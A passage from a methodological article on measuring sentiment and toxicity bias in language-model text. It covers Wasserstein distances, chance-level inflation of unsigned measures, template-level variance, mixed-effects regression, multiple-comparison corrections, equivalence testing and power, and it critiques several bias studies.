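For whole-number ratings, the integral becomes a sum. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers on a scale from 1 to 10 with people's survey answers. It adds up |F(k) − G(k)| for k from 1 to 9, then divides by 9, the largest possible distance, to get a result between 0 and 1.

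For the group that always scores 0.5 and the group split between 0 and 1, every score has to move by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5 even though the averages are equal. But the distance has no sign, so it would also be 0.5 if the second group always scored 0 or always scored 1.

Comparing the distance with the difference in means helps show what kind of disparity there is. The distance is never smaller than the absolute difference in means, and the two are equal when one group's sorted scores are at least as high as the other's at every position. In the invented example, the distance is 0.06 and the difference in means is 0.05. They are close because the man's scores are equal or higher at every position but one. A large distance with a small difference in means would point to a difference in spread.

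### Huang and colleagues' two fairness scores

Huang and colleagues arrive at the Wasserstein-1 distance from the problem of choosing a cut-off. They start with the difference between two groups' shares of positive texts, where a text is positive if its score is above a threshold τ. A model could have equal shares at one threshold and unequal shares at another. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) therefore defines a stricter standard, strong demographic parity, which requires equal shares at every threshold. To measure how far a model falls short, Huang and colleagues average the absolute difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

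W₁ = average over τ of |P(S(x) > τ) − P(S(x′) > τ)|

Here x and x′ are the two prompts of a matched pair, and S is the score of a random continuation. The result is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions. A distance of 0.10 means that, averaged over all cut-offs, the shares of positive texts differ by 10 percentage points. If the classifier gives only yes-or-no labels, the distance is the absolute difference between the two shares of positive texts, as *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves.

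Their example uses the prompts "My friend is a baker, and we" and "My friend is an accountant, and we". Google's sentiment service scored 1,000 GPT-2 continuations of each, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13. The distance alone doesn't show that the baker prompt got the more positive texts.

Huang and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair if the distance is below a chosen limit ε for every swap. They also define two averages for a whole set of prompts with M templates and K groups. Average individual fairness is the mean distance over all matched pairs:

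I.F. = 2 / (M × K × (K − 1)) × Σ W₁(x, x′)

The sum covers every template and every pair of groups. With their 10 templates and 29 occupations, it has 4,060 terms. Average group fairness first combines all the templates, then compares each group's scores with the scores of all groups together:

G.F. = (1/K) × Σ W₁(scores for group a, scores for all groups)

Despite the names, a higher value means a less fair model in both cases.

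Group fairness can be 0 even when individual fairness is not. Suppose the woman always scores 0.6 and the man 0.4 in one template, and the scores are reversed in another. Each matched pair has a distance of 0.2, so individual fairness is 0.2. Combining the templates gives both groups the same scores, half at 0.4 and half at 0.6, so group fairness is 0. In Sheng and colleagues' study, GPT-2's gender gap changed direction between respect and occupation prompts, so it would partly cancel out when the prompts are combined.

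The sizes of the two measures aren't comparable either. With two groups of equal size, the combined distribution lies halfway between them, so group fairness is only half the distance between the groups. Both measures are also averages, so a disparity that affects a single group looks smaller. If 28 occupations had identical scores and every score for the twenty-ninth were 0.2 lower, individual fairness would be 0.014 and group fairness 0.013.

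### Summaries for many groups

Subtracting the smallest average from the largest avoids this dilution. In the example with 29 occupations, it gives the full 0.2. Berrayana and colleagues do something similar with distributions, subtracting the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between any two groups from 1, so a higher score means a less biased model. But a summary of the extremes ignores every group in between, so it gives the same result whether one occupation scores badly or fourteen do.

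Another approach is to count the groups that fare badly. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) calculate the share of continuations about each group that are toxic or show negative regard, and compare it with the share for the whole prompt set. Their bias score is the percentage of groups whose share might be above the overall share, judging by the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The largest GPT-2 model scored 72% on the BOLD prompts.

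If a model treated all groups exactly alike, the upper end would be above the overall share for nearly every group, so the model would score close to 100%, even though Esiobu and colleagues describe the ideal score as zero. A model could score only 4% if 50% of its texts about one group were negative and 2% of those about each of 24 others. The overall share would be 3.9%, and with 1,000 texts per group, the upper ends for the other 24 groups would typically be below that. Esiobu and colleagues also recommend reporting the highest group's share, which would reveal this disparity.

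### Why unsigned measures are above zero by chance

Chance errors in a signed difference cancel out over many experiments, because the difference is as likely to be too high as too low. They don't cancel in an unsigned measure such as the Wasserstein-1 distance, which can't go below zero. Even if both samples come from the same distribution, the distance between their scores will almost always be positive, because the scores will almost never match exactly.

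Reshuffling the group labels shows how large this effect is. The researcher pools all the scores, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. The average over many repetitions is the distance to expect if the labels made no difference.

There are 184,756 ways to divide the twenty invented scores into two sets of ten, and the average distance over all of them, which is the distance to expect by chance, is 0.13. The actual distance of 0.06 is less than half of that, so it is no evidence of a disparity. With 1,000 continuations per prompt and scores as spread out as these, the chance value would be about 0.013. The distance between the baker and the accountant was ten times as large. Even a model that ignored the group term would usually exceed a limit ε set below the chance value.

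Small samples are a particular problem when people do the scoring. Huang and colleagues had people rate 50 sentences for each of two prompts, about a designer and an accountant, and found a distance of 0.333. If the ratings were evenly split between negative, neutral and positive, scored as 0, 0.5 and 1, the chance value would be about 0.08. The distance of 0.333 is well above that, but the 0.056 they report for a model trained to reduce the gap is below it, so that model could have a small gap or none.

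Subtracting the chance value gives a rough correction. *Augmenting Bias Detection in LLMs Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) instead multiplies a Wasserstein statistic by 1 minus the p-value from a permutation test. This shrinks results with high p-values but doesn't fully remove the chance value. When there is no real difference, the p-value averages about 0.5, so at least about half of the chance value remains on average.

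The effect grows with the number of groups, because with more groups, at least one is more likely to have an extreme average by chance. With 100 texts per group and the same spread as before, the largest and smallest averages would typically differ by 0.03 for two groups, 0.09 for ten and 0.12 for 31, even if the model treated them all alike. Berrayana and colleagues used about 300 prompts for 31 nationalities. If each prompt produced one response, each nationality had only about ten, and the largest and smallest averages could differ by 0.37 or more by chance alone. A model that writes more varied text would also show larger differences by chance, and so would look more biased.

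Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem in comparisons of classifiers' accuracy across groups. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and tested six summaries, including the difference between the largest and smallest group values and the ratio of the two. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups.

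One of the summaries, the variance of the group averages, has a simple correction:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

The standard error is the typical chance error in one group's average. The averages for the four religious groups, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.43, have a variance of 0.0036. With ten texts per group, the average squared standard error would be about 0.0081. Subtracting it from the variance would give a corrected variance below zero, which Lum and colleagues would report as zero. With 1,000 texts per group, the corrected variance would be about 0.0035, so nearly all of the observed variance would reflect real differences between the groups.

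A confidence interval doesn't solve the problem by itself. Researchers often calculate one by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from their data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy. Across 1,000 simulations, the ordinary 95% interval for the variance never contained the true value of zero. Bootstrapping adds chance variation to the variation already in the data. After correcting for both, the interval contained zero in 99.7% of simulations.

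### When differences within pairs lose their sign

Some researchers calculate the difference in scores for each matched pair of prompts and then average those differences. The average of the signed differences equals the difference in means, but the average of the absolute differences also includes random variation between individual responses.

Kumar and colleagues appear to have dropped the signs. They report average VADER scores for about 500 pairs of prompts and, separately, a "sentiment gap" for each model. The signed column below is calculated from their averages.

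| Model | Men | Women | Women minus men | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.828 | −0.002 | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.864 | +0.014 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.79 | −0.03 | 0.203 |
| Mixtral | 0.78 | 0.73 | −0.05 | 0.246 |

Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 have almost the same reported gap, although GPT-4's signed difference is about 15 times as large. For Llama 2 7B, the responses within a pair typically differed by about 0.2, but women had the higher score about as much as men did. These differences could reflect real effects in opposite directions on different prompts, or just the variation between any two responses.

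Reshuffling the labels within each pair can't separate these explanations, because swapping two numbers doesn't change their absolute difference. The researcher has to run each prompt at least twice and measure how much two responses to the same prompt differ. Even then, some of the remaining difference may come from the change in wording rather than gender, so it is still useful to compare prompts that are reworded without changing the gender or meaning.

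Keeping the sign takes some care when the original texts are about both women and men. Swapping the gender turns some into texts about men and others into texts about women, so a consistent slant raises some scores and lowers others. Yang and colleagues handle this with a simple regression:

change in score = β × d + error

The variable d is +1 when the swap makes a text female and −1 when it makes it male, so β measures the slant in one direction. The shift away from "professor" in the biography test is an estimate of β. Counting changed answers made the same effect look negligible. For the larger of two models, the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher after swapping the gender than after rewording.

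### A study of model-written news

Fang, Che and colleagues (2024) show in *Bias of AI-generated content* how much the measured disparity can depend on the formula. They gave the headlines of 8,629 articles from The New York Times and Reuters to seven models released between 2019 and 2023, and had each model write articles from them. They then assigned each sentence to women or men according to which gender's words appeared more often in it, and scored its sentiment from −1 to 1 with TextBlob.

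For each headline, Fang and colleagues calculated the average sentiment of the sentences about women in the model's article and in the newspaper's, and took the absolute difference. They did the same for men, kept the larger of the two differences, and averaged these values over all articles. The scores ranged from 0.1396 for Cohere's model to 0.1701 for GPT-2. They conclude that every model showed substantial gender bias in sentiment.

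The formula doesn't support that conclusion because it doesn't compare women with men. It measures how far a model's article is from the newspaper's, in either direction. A model that wrote more warmly than the newspaper about both genders would get a high score, and so would a second journalist who wrote a different article under the same headline.

The paper gives enough information for a rough estimate of the chance value. In the newspaper articles, 80% of the sentiment scores for women were between −0.05 and 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.12, and the scores for women in two randomly chosen articles would differ by about 0.14 on average. If both articles also mention men, and men's scores vary as much, the larger of the differences for women and men would average about 0.19. The models' scores of 0.14 to 0.17 are therefore about what one would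 get by comparing unrelated newspaper articles. The narrow confidence intervals, such as 0.1356 to 0.1436 for Cohere's model, show that Fang and colleagues estimated the score precisely, but not that bias caused it.

Their signed results look quite different. GPT-2 was more negative about women than the newspaper was in 51.3% of the articles that allowed a comparison. The share was below half for the other six models and lowest for ChatGPT, at 39.5%. Fang and colleagues also report that sentiment towards women fell by 0.12 to 0.18, but this figure covers only the articles in which it fell. Selecting articles this way produces a drop even if the model has no slant.

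Their evidence on race is stronger where they keep the sign of the difference and include all the comparable articles. Of the words that referred to White, Black or Asian people, a smaller share referred to Black people in all seven models' text than in the newspapers, by 1.9 to 11.7 percentage points. However, this compares how often each group was mentioned, not sentiment.

### Matching the measure to the question

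| Question | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model more negative about one group on average? | Difference in means | Both averages and the range of the scale |
| How much more often do readers see negative text about one group? | Difference in negative shares | Both shares, and results for other cut-offs |
| Does a difference remain after adjusting for other variables? | Odds ratio from logistic regression | The shares it implies |
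| How far apart are the best- and worst-treated groups? | Largest minus smallest group | Every group's result, the number of groups and the chance value |
| Do the scores differ in any way, including their spread? | Wasserstein-1 distance | The chance value and the signed difference in means |

For most studies of sentiment, the difference in means is the best main result, since the usual question is whether a model writes more negatively about one group. The Wasserstein-1 distance is a useful second result when a model might write about one group in more extreme terms. The table leaves out the ratio of means, which doesn't answer any of these questions well because sentiment scales have no natural zero.

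## Telling a real gap from chance

Suppose a researcher writes ten templates, fills each with "the woman" and "the man", samples 500 continuations of every prompt, and finds an average sentiment gap of −0.05. The gap might have been different if the model had produced other continuations or the researcher had written other templates. A test that accounts only for variation in the continuations can make a gap that arose by chance from the choice of templates look almost certainly real.

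### Two sources of variation

Within one prompt, scores vary from continuation to continuation with a standard deviation σ_w, which is roughly their typical distance from the prompt's average.

The gap also differs from template to template, as it did for GPT-2 between prompts about respect and prompts about work. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the templates' true gaps, meaning the gaps the researcher would find with unlimited sampling. With K templates and n continuations per term in each template, the average gap has

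variance = σ_b²/K + 2σ_w²/(Kn).

The first part of the variance comes from the choice of templates and the second from the sampling of continuations. The second part contains a 2 because each gap is the difference between two averages, both with sampling error. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the average gap over all templates of this kind.

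If σ_b = 0.10, σ_w = 0.40, K = 10 and n = 500, the templates contribute 0.10²/10 = 0.001 to the variance and the continuations contribute 2 × 0.40²/5,000 = 0.000064. The standard error is √0.001064, or about 0.033.

A researcher who ignored the templates and treated all the continuations as independent would count only the second part and get a standard error of √0.000064 = 0.008. A gap of −0.05 would then seem to be more than six standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion studies. With the correct standard error, the gap is only one and a half standard errors from zero. If the average gap over all such templates were zero, this researcher would still find a "significant" gap in about 63% of studies, instead of the intended 5%.

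| Templates | Continuations per prompt | Continuations in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 500 | 20,000 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.013 |

Doubling the number of continuations barely lowers the standard error, which would not fall below 0.0316 however many were added. Doubling the number of templates lowers it to 0.023. Spreading the original 10,000 continuations over 100 templates lowers it to 0.013 and requires no additional sampling.

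In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) makes the same argument about tests of language models, with questions in place of templates. He also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, because every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0.

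At the extreme, the formula favours thousands of templates with one continuation per prompt. That would measure the average gap well, but *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single sample per prompt mixes the effect of the wording with random variation. The researcher therefore couldn't tell which templates had a gap.

### Which templates the claim covers

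The smaller figure, 0.008, is correct only for a claim about these ten templates. A company whose product uses ten fixed prompts may need nothing more. But researchers usually want to claim that a model writes more negatively about women, which also covers templates they didn't write.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his illustration, in which two experimenters give people the same task, each using their own random selection of nouns and verbs. They get significant results in opposite directions, because each result holds only for the words that experimenter picked.

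The correction can be large. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed brain-imaging data to allow for the choice of pictures or words participants saw, and standardized effects often shrank by half or more. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) notes that most template studies of bias use few templates, often fewer than ten. In one of its examples, a sentiment classifier shows significant bias on a template, but rewording the template without changing its content changes the conclusion.

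The formula treats the templates as independent draws from a wider collection. Hand-written templates aren't a random sample, so that collection is at best the set of templates the same researcher might have written. Near-copies also add little information. If the ten templates were two ideas, each written in five wordings that share the same true gap, K would effectively be 2 and the standard error about 0.071.

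For related items like these, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar scores are within a group. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one.

### Testing the gaps template by template

The simplest sound analysis reduces each template to one number, its average score for the woman minus its average score for the man. Suppose the ten gaps are

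−0.21, −0.16, −0.13, −0.10, −0.07, −0.04, −0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.13.

The ten gaps have an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.106. The 10,000 scores can be reduced to these ten numbers because the differences between the gaps already reflect both sources of variation.

A paired t-test divides the average gap by its standard error, 0.106/√10 = 0.0335, which gives t = −1.49. With ten templates, the p-value is 0.17, meaning that if there were no average gap, a result at least this far from zero would occur in 17% of studies. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.03. The test assumes that the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with only ten.

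Some templates produce gloomy text whichever term is in the slot, and subtracting within each template removes that shared effect. Suppose the average scores for each term vary between templates with a standard deviation of 0.15. Using ten templates for the woman and ten different ones for the man would then give a standard error of 0.068, twice as large as in the paired design. Studies that use unmatched prompts, such as those in BOLD, have larger standard errors for this reason.

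Ignoring the variation between prompts produces more false positives when each demographic group has different prompts than when the groups share them. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* simulated experiments with different items in each condition and no real effect. Tests that ignored the variation between items gave false positives in 11% to 32% of cases.

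The sign-flip permutation test doesn't assume that the gaps follow a bell curve. If the term made no difference, each gap would be as likely to be positive as negative. Ten gaps have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of signs, and 186 of them give an average at least 0.05 from zero. The p-value is 186/1,024, or 0.18, close to the t-test's.

With few templates, this test cannot give a very small p-value. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models assess patients who differed only in race and sex. One part of the study used six medical cases, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/64, or 0.031. That was too large to be significant after correcting for their seven comparisons, so they relied mainly on a set of 50 cases.

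Fifty cases have too many combinations of signs to list, so Young and Matthews drew combinations at random. With 10,000 draws, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two runs on the same data. They raised the number of draws to 200,000.

Bootstrapping over templates gives a confidence interval for the average gap. The researcher draws ten templates from the original ten with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their gaps. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. In the example, it runs from about −0.11 to 0.01.

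The bootstrap interval is narrower than the t-test's, and probably too narrow. In simulations of small evaluations, Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost every case, and he advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The bootstrap is more useful for large studies and for measures without a simple standard error. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, had models rate their emotional reaction to 300 false and 300 true headlines while playing people of different races, ages and genders. Their bootstrap redrew whole headlines, keeping all 12 characters' ratings of each headline together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also redraws whole groups of related results. Redrawing individual continuations in the example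 would give the misleading 0.008 again.

| Method | What it tests or estimates |
|---|---|
| Reshuffling "woman" and "man" among the continuations within each template | Whether the terms make a difference in these templates |
| Paired t-test on template gaps | Whether the average gap over similar templates is zero, if the gaps follow a bell curve |
| Sign-flip test on template gaps | Whether the gaps are centred on zero, without assuming a bell curve |
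| Bootstrap over templates | How large the average gap, or another measure, could plausibly be over similar templates |
| Mixed-effects regression | How large the average gap is after allowing for several sources of variation at once |

None of these methods detects group-dependent error from the classifier.

### Mixed-effects regression

A mixed-effects regression uses all 10,000 scores without first averaging them. For a continuation in template t,

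score = μ + β × d + u_t + v_t × d + error,

where d is 1 for the woman and 0 for the man. The average gap is β. The random intercept u_t allows some templates to produce more positive text than others, and the random slope v_t allows the gap to differ between templates. The standard deviation of v_t is σ_b.

The regression gives nearly the same result as the paired t-test when every template has the same number of continuations. It is more useful when the numbers are unequal or when the researcher wants to adjust for another factor, such as text length. A logistic version works for the share of negative texts.

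Leaving out the random slope is an easy mistake, and in the example it would reduce the standard error to about 0.008 again. In matched pairs, the condition always varies within an item. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a minimal model with random intercepts only, but says that random slopes may be needed when the condition varies in this way.

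Leaving out a random intercept can also make the standard error too large. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 exam questions. His first regression had an intercept for each subject but none for each question, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the question intercepts lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from paired tests.

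His regression didn't need random slopes because each model answered each question only once, so any variation in the gap became part of the error. The same formula would greatly understate the uncertainty in the gap in a study with 500 continuations per prompt.

A mixed-effects regression also needs enough templates to estimate how much they vary. In the ecological simulations in *Fixed or random?*, having more than five groups made little difference to the false-positive rate. But five templates would give an interval of about ±0.13 with the values used here.

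The calculation sometimes fails altogether. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether names that signal race or gender affect how models judge applications. On an extra batch of hiring data, their regression could not separate the effect of names from that of race. The interval was five times as wide as in the original sample, although the new batch was four times as large. They then switched to a simpler regression with clustered errors for all the samples.

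The choice of random effects also determines how far a conclusion generalizes. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* pooled sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" from many models and treated the model as the random effect. Its conclusions can therefore generalize to similar models, but not to other ways of referring to one's own group and to outsiders.

### Several words for one group

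A claim about women covers more than the phrase "the woman", and the gap might be different with "the lady" or "Jennifer". Let σ_v be the standard deviation of average sentiment scores among words for the same group. If the study uses M words for each group, the choice of words adds 2σ_v²/M to the variance of the estimated gap.

With σ_v = 0.04, the standard error in the main example rises from 0.033 to 0.065 with one word per group, 0.043 with four, and 0.036 with sixteen. Adding templates doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of words. As with templates, a researcher can leave this error out if the claim is only about the exact words tested.

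Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. On a scale from 0 to 10, the other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points above those for "Greg Baker" but only 0.010 above those for "Todd Walsh". All seven comparisons used the same two White men's names, so the low ratings for "Greg Baker" made every other group look favoured.

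Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first and last names, five for each combination of race and gender. They repeated the analysis 40 times, leaving out a different pair each time, and no main result changed by more than 0.02. This check is possible in any study that uses several words per group.

### Many comparisons at once

Comparing each of ten groups with the average takes ten tests. If no group really differs and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

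The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, but it can miss real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so are all the smaller ones.

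Suppose the ten p-values are

0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.014, 0.021, 0.045, 0.13, 0.32, 0.55, 0.81.

Without a correction, six of the p-values are significant. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.005, leaves two. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five, because the fifth-smallest p-value is below its threshold of 0.025, the sixth is above its threshold of 0.030, and the larger ones are also above theirs. Bonferroni is better when researchers will conclude that a model is biased against a particular group, while Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, is better for a broad search for gaps to examine further.

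Tests that share data are not independent, which changes the chance of getting at least one false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated the six pairwise comparisons among four equally good models and found that this chance was 19%, compared with 26% for independent tests. A Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4%.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* ran two tests on each of 56 models, so it divided 0.05 by 112 and used a threshold of 0.0004. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the second part of their study, and 25 had p-values below 0.05. None remained significant after a false discovery rate correction over the whole set. Six remained significant when they applied Holm's method, a less strict version of Bonferroni, separately to each set of seven comparisons.

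Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, compared the sentiment of model-written explanations of decisions, such as refused loans, before and after swapping a personal attribute. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test based on ranks. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately to many batches of tests, defined by features such as the dataset, the model and the attribute. Correcting each batch separately makes real differences easier to find, but false ones can accumulate across batches. If 200 batches contained no real differences, about ten could produce a significant result.

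It is safest to choose the set of tests before seeing the results and to include every comparison made, not just those reported in the paper.

### "Not significant" does not mean "small"

The gap of −0.05 is not significant (p = 0.17), but its confidence interval includes gaps as large as −0.12, so the study is too imprecise to show whether there is a sizeable gap. Failing to find a disparity doesn't establish equal treatment, as AlDahoul and colleagues note about their own results. Establishing equal treatment would require an equivalence test.

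For an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that still counts as negligible. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap below the negative margin and a gap above the positive one. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between the two margins.

The table applies a margin of ±0.05 to the main example and to two invented studies with the same σ_b and σ_w. The study with 100 templates has 50 continuations per prompt, and the one with 1,000 templates has five.

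| Templates | Gap | 95% interval | Different from zero? | 90% interval | Shown to be within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.03 | No | −0.11 to 0.01 | No |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.035 to 0.015 | No | −0.031 to 0.011 | Yes |
| 1,000 | −0.03 | −0.047 to −0.013 | Yes | −0.044 to −0.016 | Yes |

Neither of the smaller studies finds a significant gap, but only the one with 100 templates shows that any gap is small. The largest study finds a significant gap that is within the margin.

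Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterward can make almost any difference look negligible. Young and Matthews used ±1 point on the pain scale, half the size of a change that patients with chronic pain would consider important. They acknowledge that this is generous for a test of bias, so they also report results for stricter margins of ±0.5 and ±0.25.

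Vohra and Ravikiran based their margins on disparities reported in an earlier study. The margin for rankings was 0.067 positions. With their original hiring sample, they could rule out only penalties larger than 0.174 positions for applicants with Black names. After they added 12,000 ranked applications, that limit fell to 0.052, which is below the margin. They disclose that they chose to collect the extra data after seeing the first result.

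### How many templates a study needs

Power is the chance that a study detects a gap of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With ten templates and a standard error of 0.033, the study can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.09 or more, and would probably miss a gap of 0.05.

Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to templates, gives the number needed to detect a gap of size δ:

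K = 7.85 × (σ_b² + 2σ_w²/n) / δ²

The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value of 2.8. For a gap of 0.05 and 500 continuations per prompt, the formula gives 34 templates and 34,000 continuations. With 50 continuations per prompt, it gives 52 templates but only 5,200 continuations. Because the formula uses a normal approximation, a t-test needs about two more templates in each case. With 50 continuations per prompt, halving the gap to 0.025 roughly quadruples the number of templates, to about 206.

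Showing that a gap is small can take even more templates. With 50 continuations per prompt and a true gap of zero, a study needs about 57 templates for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within ±0.05. If the true gap is 0.03, it needs about 254, because the interval around the estimate must be much narrower to stay within that range.

These calculations depend on σ_b and σ_w, which the researcher can estimate from a pilot study. The ten gaps in the example have a variance of 0.0112, of which sampling accounts for about 0.0006. The remaining 0.0106 gives an estimate of 0.103 for σ_b.

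Ten templates give only a rough estimate of σ_b, though, and the true value could plausibly be from about 0.07 to 0.19. At 0.19, detecting a gap of 0.05 with 50 continuations per prompt would take about 134 templates instead of 52. A cautious researcher would therefore plan for a σ_b above the pilot estimate and use any spare budget for new templates.

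## How prompts, length and sampling settings change the result

A confidence interval shows how much a gap might change if the researcher repeated the study with new templates and continuations. It doesn't account for other choices that affect the measured gap, such as the classifier, temperature and length limit. Akyürek and colleagues varied these choices on OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) and found that some changes reversed the direction of the gap between women and men.

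### The same texts with two classifiers

Akyürek and colleagues divided the average sentiment score for female prompts by the average for male prompts, so a ratio above 1 means more positive text about women. For GPT-2's continuations of the BOLD prompts, the ratio was 1.03 with VADER and 0.94 with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Both programs scored the same texts, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring.

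The GPT-3 tests used two prompt sets, two temperatures and two lengths. The second prompt set, by Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, consists of templates such as "The woman is the most". The table gives the female/male sentiment ratios.

| Prompts | Temperature | New tokens | VADER | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.0 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| BOLD | 1.0 | 30 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 10 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
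| BOLD | 0.6 | 30 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| Templates | 1.0 | 10 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Templates | 1.0 | 30 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Templates | 0.6 | 10 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Templates | 0.6 | 30 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

Ten of the sixteen ratios are above 1 and six are below. On BOLD, the two classifiers give ratios on opposite sides of 1 at every setting. On the templates, DistilBERT's ratios are all above 1, while VADER's are above or below 1 depending on the length of the generated text. A researcher who ran only one of these combinations could have reported a gap in either direction.

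These figures are ratios of means, so they are a poor guide to the size of a gap. VADER's 1.25 could come from averages of 0.10 and 0.08, a tiny difference on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratios also come without confidence intervals, so those close to 1 may differ from 1 only by chance.

Akyürek and colleagues did not test why the classifiers disagree. They may disagree because they handle neutral text differently. VADER gives a score of zero to a sentence with no words from its list. A classifier that learned only "positive" and "negative" from film reviews has to label the same sentence as one or the other, so even a small effect from a name or pronoun could change many scores. Scoring each text again with the gender swapped would test this.

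It is also not certain which classifier Akyürek and colleagues used. A footnote in the paper links to a version of DistilBERT trained to answer questions, not to classify sentiment, while the instructions published with their code specify a version trained for sentiment. The instructions are probably right, but if the question-answering version produced the scores, its disagreement with VADER means very little. The paper also describes GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion parameters but links to the small version, which has about a tenth as many.

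### Length, prompt set and the worst samples

The largest changes in the paper were in toxicity, not sentiment. VADER's sentiment ratio for GPT-2 on BOLD hardly changed with length. The toxicity ratios below are also for GPT-2, and a higher ratio means more toxic text about the first group.

| Groups compared | What changed | Toxicity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women / men, BOLD | 10 new tokens → 50 | 1.07 → 1.43 |
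| Women / men, templates | 10 new tokens → 50 | 1.27 → 1.23 |
| Sikhism / Hinduism, BOLD | 10 new tokens → 40 | 18 → 3.8 |
| Hispanic and Latino / European Americans, BOLD | Most toxic of 20 texts → ten most toxic | 1.32 → 1.05 |
| Women / men, BOLD | Most toxic of 20 texts → five most toxic | 1.14 → 1.03 |

Length can matter because a longer text has more chances to include negative content. It also changes how much of the scored text comes from the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt together with the continuation, so a BOLD prompt makes up nearly half of the scored text when the model generates only ten tokens. Scoring the continuation alone would have separated these two effects.

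A single toxic text may explain the fall from 18 to 3.8. BOLD's 12 prompts about Hinduism give only 240 texts at 20 per prompt. Suppose the average toxicity was 0.018 for Sikhism and 0.001 for Hinduism. If one text about Hinduism scored 0.9 higher, the Hinduism average would rise to about 0.0048 and the ratio would fall from 18 to 3.8. Ratios with a denominator this close to zero are too unstable to show an effect of length.

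The two prompt sets probably give different results because a model completes "The woman is the most" with a judgement, while it completes a BOLD prompt with the next part of an actor's biography. BOLD's prompts are also not matched pairs.

Two groups can have the same average toxicity while one gets more of the extreme texts. Looking only at the worst samples can reveal this difference, which matters when the concern is rare but serious insults. But the highest-scoring of 20 texts is also more likely to be a classifier error. If Detoxify scores texts too high because they contain certain names, picking the highest score selects those errors. Akyürek and colleagues did not have people check the selected texts.

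### How sampling settings can reverse a gap

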